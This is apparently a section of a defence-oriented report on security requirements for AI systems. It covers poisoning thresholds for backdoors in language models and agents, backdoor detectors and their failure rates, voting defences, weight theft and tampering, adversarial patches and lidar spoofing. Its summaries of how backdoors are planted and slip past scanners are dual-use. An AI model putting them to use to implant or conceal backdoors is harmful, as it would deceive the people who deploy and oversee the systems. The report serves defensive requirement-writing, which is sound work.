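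The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team measured the effect by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged, and 250 poisoned documents raised the score by more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. When each model trained on the usual amount of text for its size, 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The attack worked about as well on both, although the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest.

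The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model with 8 billion weights comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

Producing gibberish on command is a simple behaviour, but a commander whose report summariser starts doing it can no longer use it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later training stages of a real product. In a side experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

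Later work supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not the figure of 250. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs testing a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor reliably, even when those examples made up 49 percent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples and showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data.

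Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data, used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, and checked whether a trigger made the agent issue an attacker's command. With 0.1 percent of the pre-training data poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents) and everyday text as the trigger, their largest model (4 billion weights) issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 percent of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, it did so on about 10 percent. In one run at each of three model sizes, 250 poisoned documents produced no successful attacks. One run with 2,500 documents had a success rate of 1.4 percent.

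Some of their figures fit the constant-count rule badly. With 50,000 poisoned documents, a 1.7-billion-weight model issued the command on 21 percent of prompts, but the 4-billion-weight model, which trained on more clean text, did so on only 0.8 percent. If only the count mattered, the larger model should have issued it at least as often. But each figure comes from one run, and three runs with identical settings at the 0.1 percent level ranged from 4 to 20 percent. The rule is well supported for simple backdoors measured straight after poisoning, but unsettled for backdoors that must survive several later stages.

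The effect of model size also varies. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. The larger of two base models needed fewer poisoned examples, in tests that used at most 50. Size had the opposite effect in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which used poisoned text in public web discussions to nudge models towards favouring one name over another. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept under 15 percent. This literature doesn't give a safe limit on poisoned data that a sponsor could write into a requirement.

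### Why a percentage is the wrong unit

Suppose a requirement obliges the developer to verify the origin of 99.999 percent of the training documents. In a set of 100 million documents, that leaves 1,000 unverified, four times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. An attacker who can find out which sources escape the check will put all the poison in them.

| Records in the training set | Left unverified at 99.999 percent | Share to verify so that at most 100 remain |
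|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fewer than 1 | 99 percent |
| 1 million | 10 | 99.99 percent |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 99.9999 percent |
| 10 billion | 100,000 | 99.999999 percent |

The 100 in the last column is the number of poisoned documents that failed to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a safe limit. The same percentage is needlessly strict for a small fine-tuning set and far too lax for a web-scale one, so a threshold against backdoors should be a number of records. That number can be zero for the 50,000 photographs, because a team can trace every one.

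Filters have the same problem. A filter that removes 99 percent of poisoned documents still lets 250 through if the attacker plants 25,000. Hu and colleagues point out that a defender would need a filter that misses almost nothing.

Percentages do suit availability poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and found that the damage roughly follows a power law:

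$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the training data, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how long it has trained. The study did not measure backdoors. A sponsor can reasonably cap the increase in perplexity with a percentage.

### Provenance records and signed datasets

A provenance record lists where a piece of data came from, who collected it and when, and who has labelled or edited it since. A signature makes the record hard to forge. The data custodian computes a hash of each file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs the full list of hashes with a secret key. Before training, a program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. This detects any altered, added or missing file unless the attacker also has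 the key. Official guidance on AI data security recommends both provenance records and signatures.

Together they support a requirement with a hard threshold: the training run shall use no record without a signed origin. They also fill the gap in CSA-10, since the signed list can serve as the dataset's entry in the parts list.

The signature only proves that a photograph hasn't changed since the custodian signed it, so it doesn't rule out poisoning before then. Even pictures from the team's own aircraft can be poisoned, because an adversary who expects to be photographed can choose how its vehicles look that day.

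Provenance is weaker still for text from the open web. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27 percent of one widely used training corpus. A record naming Wikipedia as the source would be accurate even for the poisoned text. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight, but a reputable site may have a comment section that anyone can write in. A team that buys a pre-trained model may get no provenance records. It should then treat all of pre-training as unverified and focus on limiting what the model can do.

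### Inspecting the data and the finished model

Developers can search the data for poison before training, but this works best on poison that looks odd. Hu and colleagues' more effective documents read like ordinary technical prose, and the more effective trigger was text that appears in normal work, so a filter for strange strings or suspicious formatting would find little.

The alternative is to examine the trained model, but normal performance tests don't reveal poisoning. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one.

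Specialised detectors do better. The largest effort to build them was TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights. It is fast but works less well as models grow. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

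Research teams submitted their detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen. The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a round on language models, where the backdoors worked more than 95 percent of the time, four detectors scored 1. Evaluators then tried these four on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the score fell to roughly 0.5. In an earlier round on question-answering models, a similar change typically lowered the score by less than 0.05.

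Twelve models is a small sample, and the two rounds gave different results. Still, a sponsor can't treat a perfect score as a guarantee about the next model. An unreliable backdoor may be enough for an attacker who gets many attempts, such as one targeting a vehicle finder that processes thousands of images a day.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can pick up accidental shortcuts from their data that behave much like backdoors, and that many detectors react to harmless differences in training. The weight-based method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in its tests, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, which had simply been trained at a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). A correction removed both false alarms. For one model family, however,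 the alarm threshold is based on a single clean model. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also marked clean models as suspicious, and the paper leaves open how many unknown backdoors it would catch.

A scanner with seemingly good error rates can still raise many false alarms when a procurement office checks a large number of models. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports catching 96.55 percent of backdoored adapters for image generators, with false alarms on 10.95 percent of clean ones. If suppliers offer 1,000 adapters and 10 contain backdoors, a scanner with these rates raises about 118 alarms, of which about 10 are real. Someone has to investigate or discard the roughly 108 clean adapters it flags. That may be acceptable for a weapon, where replacing a clean model is a small loss compared with a mission failure, but unreasonable for an office tool.

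Methods that observe only a model's outputs have been less successful so far. One approach lets the model generate text freely, hoping it will reproduce its own poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of this approach in which 1 output in 512 was related to the backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports tests of two methods on six models. The better method found a trigger in about 2 percent of its iterations, and on one of the models neither method found anything.

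Inspecting models before acceptance is worth requiring as a screen. The sponsor should specify how well the scanner must perform, for example that it shall flag at least 90 percent of the backdoored models and at most 5 percent of the clean models in a hidden test set. The set needs to include both weak and strong backdoors, and clean models trained with a variety of settings. A model that fails should go back to the supplier, because Reese and colleagues consider completely removing a backdoor an unsolved problem.

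### Training in parts and taking a vote

One family of defences comes with a proof. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part by its content alone, so adding a record doesn't move any of the others. One poisoned record can therefore corrupt only one model and change only one vote.

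Let $V_1$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $V_2$ the number for the runner-up. In the worst case, each corrupted model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore cannot change after $k$ changes to the training data if

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

Suppose 11 models vote on a photograph, 9 for "vehicle" and 2 for "no vehicle". The gap is 7, so the answer holds for $k = 3$. Three corrupted models would bring the vote to 6–5, and a fourth would change the result to 5–6. Adding or removing a training photograph counts as one change, and replacing one counts as two.

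The proof still applies if the training data already contain up to three poisoned additions. The ensemble gives the answer it would have given without them, though that answer may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the poisoning. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) extends the reasoning to backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

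This protects better when each model needs less data to be accurate. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images for handwritten digits, but against only nine for small colour photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each record to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes $n$ clean examples, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of $N$ can tolerate is at most proportional to $N/n$. If this is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

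Voting also makes extra clean data useful against poisoning, whereas in Souly and colleagues' experiments more clean text did nothing to dilute the poison. A larger clean dataset can be split into more parts, and with each additional pair of parts, the vote can tolerate one more poisoned record.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the method to language models that choose which software tool to call. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the vote produce a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, against 40 percent without fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove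 most of the delay. In a separate test with 20 parts, they poisoned 10 percent of the data, far beyond what the proof covers. Voting still cut one attack's success rate from 49 to 6 percent.

The guarantee covers only fine-tuning. All 500 models started from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every model's vote. Applying the method to pre-training looks infeasible at present. Tolerating 250 poisoned documents requires splitting the training text into at least 501 parts. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, a 501-way split would leave about 520 million tokens in each part, less than a tenth of the smallest training set in their study.

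For a small classifier such as the vehicle finder, though, a sponsor could require that the vote certify the answer on 80 percent of test photographs against 20 changed records. To check this, a tester would confirm that the models were trained separately and then count the votes. The developer would have to try it to find out whether the finder was still accurate enough.

### One requirement to write and one to leave out

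The following requirement can go into a contract today: "When an attacker can write to the training-data store but does not hold the signing key, the training process shall use no record that differs from the signed list." To verify it, a test team alters 500 records, adds 500 and deletes 500 (the figures are invented), then starts a training run. The system passes if it reports all 1,500 changes and refuses to train on the altered and added records. The requirement needs only ordinary technology, and its threshold is a count, so two testers would reach the same verdict. It covers only what happens after signing, so the sponsor should also ban records of unknown origin.

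Nobody can verify the requirement a sponsor might prefer to write, "The training data shall contain no poisoned records". If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a tester who samples at random has to read about 1.2 million documents for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one poisoned one. The tester then has to recognise it, which may be impossible from the record alone, because a poisoned record can be an ordinary-looking photograph with the correct label that differs from a clean one only in the intent of whoever planted it.

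Rewriting the requirement as "The model shall contain no backdoor" means the tester has to check the finished model without knowing the trigger or being able to try every possible input. If a scanner finds nothing, the tester can't tell whether the model is clean or the scanner missed a backdoor.

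## What can be required for weights that may be stolen or altered?

Theft and tampering need separate requirements because they harm a mission in different ways. Theft leaves the original weights in place, so the system works as before, but its owner can't make the weights secret again. Tampering changes what the system does, but the owner can detect the change and load a clean copy. Mitigation and recovery therefore make sense for tampering but apply only partly to theft.

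CSA-04, on stored data, covers both theft and alteration of weights, but the sample wording from Joint Staff J6 doesn't specify an attacker. Stopping a lone hobbyist takes very different protection from stopping a foreign intelligence service, so the sponsor has to specify the attacker before writing a threshold.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) contains the best-known scale for weight theft. The report deals with frontier models, the most capable of their time, and does not cover tampering. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and identifies 38 ways to steal the weights. Only five are specific to AI. The others, which include exploiting unpatched software, bribing employees and armed break-ins, could be used to steal any valuable file.

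Strong protection on one route to the weights doesn't make up for a gap on another. A guarded server is little help if a researcher keeps a second copy on a laptop. *Security*, a May 2025 talk about protecting data centres and weights, reports that this still happened at some developers.

RAND sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same categories to the theft of research know-how.

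| Level | Operation it should stop | Upper size of the operation | Examples of measures | Nearest military threat tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access control and logs | 1 |
| SL2 | OC2: opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers | 2 |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million, or an employee with access | Interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security | 2 |
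| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Output limits built into hardware; four layers | 3 to 5 |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Complete network isolation; eight layers | 5 |

The last column is a judgement, because the military tiers describe adversaries while RAND's categories describe single operations. The Joint Staff uses Russia's SVR as its example for tier 5, but most SVR operations are presumably not among Moscow's few highest priorities, so they belong in OC4.

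Confusing the two scales would do the most harm at level 3. Tier 3 on the military scale means a well-resourced nation-state, whereas SL3 is meant to stop criminals and disgruntled employees. A sponsor with a category 3 system who asks for SL3 because the numbers match has asked for too little protection. The military scale's model threat statements also omit insiders, whom RAND's experts generally considered a major risk.

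A security level is an outcome, which is what a requirement should specify. The measures in the table are controls, and RAND offers them for calibration, not as a compliance standard. But a system at SL4 can only "likely" stop a standard state operation, and RAND attaches no percentage to the word. The most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year. If a system stops each attempt with a probability of 95 percent, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

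$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A tester could check SL3 fairly directly by hiring ten specialists for several months with a budget of $1 million. Testing SL4 would cost ten times as much, and the tester would also have to imitate a state's ability to intercept communications. Nobody will spend $1 billion on testing SL5, so any claim to have reached it must rest on tests of individual parts of the system and an argument that the whole system is secure enough.

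### The highest level, and what developers claim

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The most detailed attempt to change that is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. Under the draft, weights sit in "enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site and run only approved, signed code. The chips have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them.

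Current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attack. The isolation is also expensive, and it may rule out training one model across several sites.

According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), private firms can't reach SL5 alone because they lack the government's counterintelligence support and secure locations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. A military sponsor has an advantage because it already has cleared staff and shielded rooms. Its supplier may have neither but probably keeps a copy of the weights, so the requirement has to cover every copy.

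SL5 can also conflict with survivability. RAND's version puts security well ahead of availability and allows no way to recover a lost encryption key. That is sensible for a laboratory guarding a secret, but a unit at war that loses the key also loses the model. The sponsor has to decide whether that is worse than a leak.

It's hard to tell from developers' policies which of RAND's security levels they meet. Anthropic, for example, uses its own AI Safety Levels, and its ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures that make weights harder to steal, which the company first deployed with Claude Opus 4. A new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, the new version keeps the ASL-3 measures, extends security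 to cover threats from insiders, and names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the industry.

A company that recommends SL4 to its industry may not have reached it. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. It now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. IAPS's *After Mythos* judges that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. On RAND's scale, that would put them below SL4 and perhaps below SL3. A buyer should ask for evidence about the particular weights it is buying.

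### Limiting how fast weights can leave

Large models have one advantage against theft, which is that a thief has to move a very big file. If the weights take up $S$ bytes and the connection lets out at most $r$ bytes per second, copying them takes at least

$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes | 100 megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours | 80 seconds |
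| 1 gigabyte per day | 1,000 days | 100 days | 2.4 hours |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years | 10 days |

The bottom row uses one of RAND's examples, which works out at roughly 100 bytes per second. The middle column is there because a thief may not need the whole file. If a one-terabyte model stores each weight in 16 bits, rounding every weight to 4 bits shrinks it to 250 gigabytes, and it still works decently. Many large models consist of specialised parts, and a quarter of those parts might be dangerous enough, which brings the total to about 63 gigabytes. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

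The limit on how much can leave has to apply to all users together. RAND suggests that less than 1 percent of the weights should be able to leave in a year. It also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take 100 gigabytes in two months.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. They let each organisation set the figure. Some of RAND's experts thought the idea of a limit extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

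Whether a limit on outgoing data can protect the weights seems to depend on the model. A terabyte-sized model that answers in text can work under a tight limit. At one gigabyte a day, the weights of a 100-megabyte vehicle finder could be stolen in a few hours, hidden among its reports. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes weights much larger than the outputs, and ask for other controls where they are not.

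### What to require if theft cannot be undone

An owner can't restore the secrecy of stolen weights. Unlike a stolen password, which the owner can change, the weights keep working on any suitable computer, and the owner can't tell how many copies exist. RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps two, as permanently leaked. The owner can train a replacement, but the thief keeps the old model, and attacks developed on it may also work on a replacement trained on similar data.

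A requirement can still limit how much of the weights a thief can take before anyone notices. If data can leave at a rate of at most $r$ and detection takes a time $T$, the thief gets at most $r \times T$. At one gigabyte a day, detection within a day limits the loss to 1 percent of a model whose useful size is 100 gigabytes. RAND doubts that such a small share is worth protecting, but warns that this may change. A tester can check the detection deadline by trying to smuggle out a dummy file and timing the alarm.

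The sponsor can also make each theft less valuable. An aircraft that only has to find trucks doesn't need to carry the larger model that headquarters uses for planning. If different units fly with separately trained models, a thief who steals one probably learns less about the others, though the size of this benefit needs testing.

The most dependable requirement assumes that the weights have already been stolen: "The system shall meet its thresholds when the adversary has held an exact copy of the weights for six months." The tester gives the weights to the attack team, so an undetected leak can't invalidate the result. Cryptographers have long assumed, similarly, that the enemy knows how a cipher works, and they keep only the key secret. A learned system has no equivalent of the key, so it may be unable to meet a useful threshold under this condition.

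### Copying through queries

An attacker who can only send queries may still be able to copy a model through model extraction, which recovers actual weights, or distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the answers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one complete layer from each of two OpenAI models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). One layer is a small part of a model. Distillation produces only an approximate copy, but that may be good enough for rehearsing attacks.

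An outbound limit doesn't help much here, because the system's purpose is to send out answers. For SL3 and above, RAND recommends limiting queries per account and looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, since one attacker can open many. Its experts agreed mainly that nobody knows how feasible these query-based attacks are.

A sponsor could set the threshold by how much the copy helps an adversary attack the original. A test team would train an imitation using, for example, 100,000 queries, and the requirement would limit how often attacks that succeed against the imitation also succeed against the original. This suits a model with many outside users. The vehicle finder takes queries only from its own aircraft, so an adversary normally cannot query it, but could if it recovered a downed aircraft.

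### Weights on a captured device

Someone who captures a drone has its chips, its stored weights and plenty of time to attack them. Encryption protects the weights while the device is switched off, but the chip has to decrypt them to use them. Smith and Ingram cite an attack in which someone with physical access to a graphics processor could extract an entire model from the unencrypted data travelling to the processor.

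CSA-01 asks for anti-tamper measures on critical components, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest chips that erase sensitive data when they detect tampering. Like the self-wiping function in the Joint Staff's patrol vehicle, such chips can misfire, so the requirement needs to limit both what an attacker can recover and how often units erase their weights by mistake. With invented figures, it might read: "Ten specialists with five captured units shall be unable to recover usable weights from any of them within 60 days, and units in service shall wrongly erase their weights no more than once per 10,000 flight hours." The 60-day limit is useful only if the sponsor can replace the model in about that time.

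A captor who can't read the weights might still keep the drone running and feed it as many pictures as they like. A decryption key that expires would stop this. The key should outlast the longest planned mission and not depend on radio contact, because an enemy could then disable the model by jamming.

### Detecting altered weights

Anyone who can write to the weight file can change what the model does, possibly very selectively. Smith and Ingram cite research in which simple changes to a face recogniser's weights made it fail only on particular people. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal this failure.

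Weights can be protected in the same way as signed datasets. The developer computes a hash of the weight file and signs it, and the device recomputes the hash before loading the model. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check detects subtle alterations too. The device must run the check before opening the file, because some file formats allow a model to run code when opened. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular public library of models, and more were still being found a year later.

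Developers often compress a model to fit on a small device by rounding its weights to fewer bits. This changes the file and invalidates the original signature. Smith and Ingram also cite several studies of models in which the rounding triggers malicious behaviour. The developer should therefore test and sign the rounded version, since that is what the device will run.

An intruder who controls a computer can make it skip a check of its own weights. With attested hardware, the chip hashes the software and weights as they load at startup and signs the result with a key that its manufacturer built in. A separate computer compares this report with the approved values and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if they match. Thiergart and colleagues ask buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the attestations are valid and that the chips reject unsigned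 code.

All this supports a firm requirement: "When an attacker can write to the device's storage but does not hold the signing key, the system shall load no altered weights." A test team can check this by changing one weight in each of 1,000 copies and confirming that the system loads none of them.

As with datasets, a signature can't show that the weights were sound when the developer signed them. If poisoned training documents gave the model a backdoor, the weights will still pass the signature check. Ordinary software has the same weakness. Russia's SVR inserted malicious code into a SolarWinds update before the company signed it, so the update carried a genuine signature.

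### Faults in memory

Checking the weights when they are loaded can't detect later changes to them in memory. Memory chips store bits as electric charges, and a fault can turn a 0 into a 1. Such faults happen by accident, but another program on the same machine can also cause them.

A few well-chosen faults can ruin a model. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, simulated faults in an image classifier whose weights took up 93 million bits. Flipping 13 selected bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, while flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point. Accidental faults are therefore mostly harmless, and an attacker needs to know which bits matter. The researchers used the weights to find those bits, so stealing the weights first makes this attack easier.

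In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced real faults in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. A single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from about 80 percent to less than 1 percent. The usual protection is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair isolated faults. This protection slowed the models by up to 10 percent.

The system can also keep recomputing the hash of the weights in memory. At one gigabyte per second, this takes a tenth of a second for a 100-megabyte vehicle finder and about 17 minutes for a one-terabyte model. The check is therefore fastest for small models, which are the hardest to protect from theft with an outbound limit.

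For the vehicle finder, a sponsor could require the system to detect any change to the weights in memory within two seconds and stop using them. A tester can flip bits and time the response. The sponsor also has to specify what takes over, and whether the system may go back to an earlier version of the weights.

### Models whose weights are public

RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. A programme that builds on such a model doesn't have to pay to keep the weights secret, and outsiders can inspect the model for flaws. The programme also can't mistakenly rely on the secrecy of weights that may already have leaked.

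Using a public model lets the adversary rehearse attacks before the system enters service. Fine-tuning on private data changes the weights, but the adversary still knows the starting point. How much this matters depends on how long the weights would otherwise have stayed secret. If the vehicle finder flies on hundreds of drones, the enemy will probably get hold of one fairly soon, so choosing a public model gives up little secrecy. The weights of a large planning model in a single guarded building might stay secret for years. Publishing the weights is an even worse idea if the model's abilities are dangerous in themselves.

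Integrity matters just as much for public weights, because anyone can upload an altered copy under a familiar name. Smith and Ingram describe a similar attack from late 2022, when attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and the standard installer downloaded it instead of the real one.

A sponsor should check the downloaded weights against a hash signed by the publisher, and keep its own signed copy in case the publisher changes or withdraws the file. If someone later finds a backdoor in the model, every programme that recorded the hash can check within minutes whether it is running the same weights.

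## What can be required when the attack arrives through the sensors?

An attacker who can't reach the training data or the weights can still choose what the system's sensors pick up. CSA-06, on hardening attack surfaces, can't prevent this. Joint Staff J6 wants the system to block communication with unauthorised parties. That works for the computer inside a drone but not for its camera, which has to take in images of enemy trucks to find them.

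Encryption under CSA-03 doesn't help a camera either, because sunlight reflected off a truck can't be encrypted. It does help when the signal comes from a friendly transmitter, as with military satellite-navigation receivers, which can use encrypted signals that are hard to counterfeit. For a camera, the requirement has to cover what the system does with hostile input.

### How a small change fools a classifier

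Training holds the photographs fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Evasion holds the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph to raise it:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, u\big)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $u$ the right answer, $h_\theta$ the model and $L$ the loss. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$. Starting from a photograph that the model gets right, the attacker calculates how each pixel affects the loss, much as a training algorithm does for each weight. The attacker then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and repeats this until the answer is wrong or the change reaches $\varepsilon$.

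Tiny changes to an image can fool a model because there are so many pixels. A colour photograph of 500 by 500 pixels consists of 750,000 numbers between 0 and 1. If changing one number by 0.01 can lower the model's score for "vehicle" by 0.00001, changing all 750,000 that way lowers it by 7.5. When the score is the logarithm of the odds, as is usual, that cuts the model's probability of a vehicle from 97 percent to about 2 percent. Random noise of the same size moves the score by about 0.01, because the effects nearly cancel out. A model can therefore cope well with a grainy camera and still fail under attack, so testing with random noise can't replace testing with an attacker.

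Attackers who lack the target model's weights can prepare a change to its input on their own model and hope it also works on the target. On a battlefield they usually can't edit the digital image. They can change part of the physical scene as much as they like, but the change has to keep working as the distance, angle and light vary.

### Patches and paint

Woo and Lee (2026) ran the experiment closest to the vehicle finder, in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. With full knowledge of the detector, they designed printed patterns to lower its confidence that a car was present. They then filmed three cars from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres.

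At the first site, a printed sheet of one square metre on the car's roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of normal. At the second, confidence fell to 21 percent in shade, but only to 51 and 75 percent in two tests in sunlight. Strips around the car lowered confidence the most when the researchers pasted them into images digitally, but once printed they lowered it less than the roof sheet did.

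An attack can lower a detector's confidence without making it miss a car. If a detector is normally 0.9 confident and reports anything above 0.5, cutting its confidence to 75 percent of normal (0.675) leaves the car detected, while cutting it to 25 percent (0.225) hides it. A requirement should therefore count missed cars at the reporting threshold that operators will use.

Woo and Lee also tried a random pattern in their digital tests. A standard score for detection accuracy fell from 56 to 6 with the designed roof patch and to 20 with the random one. They attribute the drop mainly to the designed pattern, which fits their confidence figures. On the accuracy score, however, the random pattern accounts for 36 of the 50 lost points, so this detector might also have trouble with an ordinary tarpaulin.

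Armies have also started with cheap methods, which require neither the model's weights nor a computer. In June 2026 Russian military trucks appeared with vivid stripes, apparently to confuse Ukrainian drones that use AI. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys explains that the stripes make trucks look unlike the images in the training data. Any one paint scheme would have "a brief shelf life", because the drones' makers could retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks. SOFX, a military news site, cautions that it is unclear whether the stripes give any meaningful protection. RFE/RL recalls an earlier case in which, according to a US official, tyres laid on the wings of Russian aircraft confused many vision models.

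Complete products can be much harder to fool than the AI models inside them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether patches designed on publicly available AI models could hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and the other two worked reliably. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent reported in the papers that introduced the attacks.

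One likely reason is that the cars remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If each of $n$ moments is independent and the attack succeeds with probability $p$ each time, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^{\,n}, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.9$ and ten moments, hiding a sign works only 35 percent of the time. But the same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign, because one success is enough. With $p = 0.1$, the fake sign works 65 percent of the time. The effect is probably smaller in practice because the moments aren't independent, and a patch that works in one frame will often work in the next. Still, a threshold for the vehicle finder should apply to a whole pass over a vehicle, and it needs a matching limit on false vehicles.

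### False echoes and false positions

Radar and lidar send out pulses, of radio waves and laser light respectively, and measure distance by timing the echo. If an echo takes a time $t$ to return at the speed of light $c$, the object is at distance

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

A false radar echo that arrives one microsecond late therefore puts the object 150 metres too far away.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used roadside lasers to make real objects disappear from a moving car's lidar. The car drove at 60 km/h on a straight, flat road, and the attack began at a range of 110 metres. It succeeded at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which was its braking distance. In a separate test, a car controlled by widely used self-driving software failed to detect an object the size of an SUV. The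 attackers knew the height of the lidar, and one version of the attack also required some knowledge of its scan timing.

Some newer lidars encode their pulses so that they can recognise their own echoes. This was meant to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but it also weakened earlier attacks considerably. A newer attack by Sato and colleagues still removed over 96 percent of the measured points within a sector 20 degrees wide. Stronger codes would take more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, so a sponsor can't simply require them.

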